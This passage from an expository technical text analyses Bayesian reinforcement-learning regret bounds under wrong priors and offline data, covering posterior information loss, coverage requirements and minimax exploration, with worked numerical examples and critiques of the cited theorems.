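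L is also only partly observable. Held-out tasks show which of two models has the lower log loss, but calculating L requires the log loss of the true distribution. For outcomes of 0 or 1, a model's own log loss is an upper limit on L, but it can be far too high. Over ten tosses of a fair coin, even a perfect model has a log loss of 6.9, although its L is 0.

### Actions that a wrong prior rules out

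Under posterior sampling, an action whose probability of being best starts below 1/H is tried less than once on average. This avoids a lot of exploration when the advance information is accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 articles and 10,000 periods, and the headlines leave about 20 articles with a better than 1-in-10,000 chance of being best. The general regret bound is 0.59 per period, while the version Cai and colleagues prove for this situation is 0.18.

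They show with a counterexample that the same screening does lasting harm when the prior is wrong. Each arm is labeled safe or risky with equal probability. A safe arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. A risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad. Good and bad risky arms are in fact equally common, but the agent's prior gives the good kind a probability of only 1/H².

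With two arms and H = 100, half of all tasks have one safe arm and one risky arm, and in half of those the risky arm is the good kind. Posterior sampling tries that arm with probability 1/10,000 in each period, so it has only about a 1% chance of trying it in the task's 100 periods. It therefore almost always loses 1/4 per period in these tasks. Since they make up a quarter of all tasks, the average loss over all tasks is at least about 0.06 per period, and it does not fall as H grows.

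Cai and colleagues offer this example as evidence that the penalty for a wrong prior can't, in general, fade with time. The example does show a lasting loss, but it is weak evidence that their penalty is the right size. The KL divergence in the example is ½ ln(H/2), which is 1.96 for H = 100. The penalty is the square root of that, 1.4 per period, which is more than any agent can lose. The two-door problem is better evidence for using the square root.

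The example also depends on a prior that gets worse as the horizon H grows. For one risky arm, the largest ratio of the true prior to the agent's is H²/2, or 5,000 here. If the priors stay fixed as H grows and this ratio is a finite C, Russo and Van Roy's argument limits the regret per period to C · √(|A| ln|A|/(2H)). This limit goes to zero as H grows, so for such priors the constant penalty overstates the long-run loss.

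### Posterior information loss

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to MDPs. The agent receives N recorded transitions from the true MDP and can't experiment before deployment. It computes a posterior from these transitions, uses it as the prior of a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and plans a history-dependent policy. The paper's theorem bounds this policy's regret in the true MDP.

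Their measure of error is the posterior information loss. For a policy π it is

I(π) = E_θ E_(s,a) [ KL(true next state and reward ‖ prediction of θ) ],

with θ drawn from the posterior and (s, a) from the state–action pairs that π meets in the true MDP. The paper defines the weights on those pairs through a two-stage random draw, but they reduce to the usual discounted ones, (1 − γ)γ^t for step t. The main theorem is

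regret ≤ 2R_max · sup over π of √(1 − exp(−I(π)/(1 − γ))),

where R_max is the range of the one-step reward divided by 1 − γ, the most any agent can lose.

The proof follows the derivation above, with discounting. The one-step errors, weighted by γ^t, sum to I(π)/(1 − γ). Fellows and colleagues replace Pinsker's inequality with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), whose bound never exceeds 1. For small errors, this bound is larger than Pinsker's by a factor of √2, so the smaller of the two bounds is the better choice.

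Because of the factor of 2, the bound can still exceed R_max. It does so once I(π) passes 0.288(1 − γ), which is 0.029 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0029 for γ = 0.99. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only if the model predicts very well at every step.

The bound is also loose because it averages the KL errors of the separate candidates, whereas the planner uses their average forecast. Suppose world G is true and the posterior gives G probability 0.99 and B 0.01. The agent's forecast for the untried action has a KL error of only ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01. But B assigns zero probability to a reward of 1, so its own KL error is infinite, and so is I(π) for any policy that tries the action. The theorem therefore allows a regret of 2R_max even though the agent is 99% sure of the truth.

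Gaussian models avoid infinite values and make I(π) easier to estimate. If each candidate predicts a mean and all share the true noise variance σ², then I(π) splits exactly into two terms, each divided by 2σ²:

- the squared error of the posterior's average prediction
- the variance of the candidates' predictions around that average

Suppose the true mean is 1.0, σ = 1, and two equally likely candidates predict 1.1 and 1.3. The average of their predictions is off by 0.2 and the variance of their predictions is 0.01, so the error is (0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.025. If the error were the same at every step and γ were 0.9, the bound would be 94% of R_max.

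The agent can calculate the variance from its own posterior. Fellows and colleagues estimate the squared error on held-out records, which requires subtracting the noise if the system is noisy. They tune the model so that the variance and squared error are roughly equal and their sum is small. A squared error far above the variance indicates a posterior that is confident and wrong.

### How fast the bound shrinks with data

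With d unknown parameters and enough data, Fellows and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most

2R_max · √(1 − exp(−Cd/((1 − γ)N))),

which is of order R_max · √(d/((1 − γ)N)) for large N. The constant C depends on the problem and the theorem gives no value for it. The curve is flat at first, because a small dataset leaves the agent with little besides its prior. Taking C = 1, γ = 0.99 and d = 80,000, roughly the number of weights in one of the networks they use, the bound stays above R_max until N reaches about 28 million. They point out that the effective number of parameters may be much smaller than d.

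The theorem assumes that some parameter value describes the true dynamics exactly. The likelihood must be smooth, with finitely many best-fitting parameter values and a well-defined peak at each, and the prior must be continuous and cover the whole parameter space. Finally, the theorem assumes that averages over the dataset converge to averages under the state–action distribution of the policy π in I(π). Fellows and colleagues say that only very irregular sampling would violate this last assumption. But the bound takes the worst case over all policies, and one dataset can't match the state–action distributions of all of them.

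An appendix drops the assumption that the model class contains the truth. Let ε_miss be the smallest average KL error that any parameter value achieves, and ε_Bayes the amount by which the planner falls short of optimal under its own belief. The proof gives

2R_max · √(1 − exp(−C(d²/((1 − γ)N) + ε_miss/(1 − γ)))) + ε_Bayes.

(The formula printed in the theorem is different. It has the square root inside the exponential, which would allow a regret of more than 5R_max even with a perfect model and unlimited data.) As N grows, only ε_miss and ε_Bayes remain. For small ε_miss, the regret bound is then of order √ε_miss/(1 − γ)^1.5, whereas a bound based on TV has (1 − γ)² in the denominator. This is the discounted form of the reduction from H² to H^1.5, and it has the same weakness with rare events.

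Here too, the data must match the policy. In the earlier task with high and low effort, the agent assumes low effort always has the same chance of success, θ. The best policy uses low effort only after a success, when it succeeds 90% of the time, so θ = 0.9 fits every low-effort outcome under that policy, and the policy's ε_miss is zero. But if low effort succeeds 60% of the time in the recorded data, the posterior converges to θ = 0.6. Its average KL error along the best policy's path is then about 0.21 per step, however large N is.

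### Forecasting a policy's value in five environments

Fellows and colleagues tested whether they could use the posterior to predict, before deployment, how much reward a policy would earn. They used two simple control tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They approximated the posterior with an ensemble of neural networks, each trained from a different random initialization. Their prediction was the policy's median total reward across environments drawn from this ensemble. They repeated this for datasets of increasing size, with three random seeds.

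The actual rewards fell within the predicted range wherever the squared error and the variance roughly agreed. They didn't agree for small HalfCheetah datasets, which correctly indicated that the forecasts were unreliable. They agreed in Hopper, but the predicted range stayed wide even with more data.

The Bayesian forecast was compared with fitted Q-evaluation, an existing method that estimates a policy's value from records. Fitted Q-evaluation can't handle policies with memory, so both methods evaluated policies whose memory was reset at every step. In HalfCheetah, counting only datasets that passed the agreement check, the average error was 120 for the Bayesian forecast and 470 for fitted Q-evaluation. In Hopper, it was 70 and 550, respectively. When the Bayesian forecast was wrong, it tended to be too low.

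They also used the forecast to choose settings for four other offline learning algorithms. In 18 of 28 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the forecast had a strong, statistically significant positive correlation with actual reward. In one combination, on a Walker2d dataset, the correlation was significant but negative (−0.53), so choosing by the forecast would tend to favor worse settings.

In terms of the three brackets, these experiments measure the agent's error about the policy it follows. They don't measure how much better another policy could have done or test the regret bound. The datasets for the five environments were also favorable, because Fellows and colleagues made sure they contained poor, medium and expert behavior.

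### What the data must cover

The proof of the regret bound uses I(π) for only two policies, the one the agent deploys and the best one for the true MDP. The agent doesn't know which policy is best, so the theorem uses the largest value of I(π) over all policies.

The ten-step example shows why the error on visited states can't replace this supremum. Suppose world G is true, the agent gives it a probability of 0.08, and the dataset contains a million uses of the safe action. The squared error and the variance on the dataset are both zero, so the miscalibration check passes, even though the agent will choose the safe action and lose half of the attainable reward.

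The agent could use its posterior alone to compute the variance of the predicted reward for a policy that tries the other action. This variance is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.07. The squared error is (1 − 0.08)² = 0.85, and estimating it requires at least one record of the untried action. The variance is a weaker warning the more confident the agent is in its false belief. If the agent gave G a probability of 0.001, the variance would fall to 0.001 while the squared error rose to nearly 1.

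Let μ be the distribution of state–action pairs in the data, and express the coverage requirement as a number c such that no pair is more than c times as frequent under π as under μ. Every term in I(π) is nonnegative, so I(π) is at most c times the same error averaged over the data. For small errors, the bound on the loss grows by a factor of √c. If the untried action appears at 1% of steps in the data and the best policy uses it at every step, c is 100 and the bound is ten times larger. In problems with many steps, c can be very large. For example, an agent that picks at random between two actions reaches a state that requires ten correct choices in a row only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

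When the data don't cover the best policy, a weaker guarantee is still possible. The argument with three brackets also works if π* is replaced by any other policy. An agent that also keeps its own policy close to the data can therefore be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy the data cover. In the example, the best covered policy is to play safe forever, and the agent matches it exactly.

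An agent that can still collect data could aim for coverage directly. *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) gives an algorithm designed to minimize the largest estimation error over all state–action pairs. A bound on this error holds for every policy, because the average error over the pairs a policy visits cannot exceed the largest error.

Their agent has a Dirichlet prior for each pair. Let β be the number of real and imaginary counts for a pair, and μ(s′) the predicted probability of next state s′. The posterior variance of the transition probabilities, summed over next states, is

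(1 − Σ_s′ μ(s′)²)/(β + 1).

The agent's reward is this variance raised to a power κ of at least 1. It plans in the average model and must plan to visit every pair at some minimum rate. In tests on discretized versions of Pendulum, Mountain Car and Taxi with 20 random seeds each, every setting of κ ended with a lower worst-case error than five other exploration methods. The difficult states in Pendulum were those near upright at low speed, which random actions seldom reach.

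Even with this accuracy, the limit on lost reward can be loose. With 100 states, a Euclidean distance of 0.02 between the true and estimated probabilities allows a TV error of up to 0.1, for which the simulation lemma gives a loss of up to 9 out of 10 over ten steps. The variance also depends on the prior. With 900 imaginary counts per pair, it is below 0.0012 before the agent has seen any data, so the minimum rate of visits must be high enough to correct a confident but wrong prior.

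That minimum rate requires a policy that keeps returning to every state. No such policy exists in the earlier example with world D, where the first use of the untried action permanently ends all reward. The agent can obtain a record of that action only by trying it, which means taking the risk that the record would help it assess.
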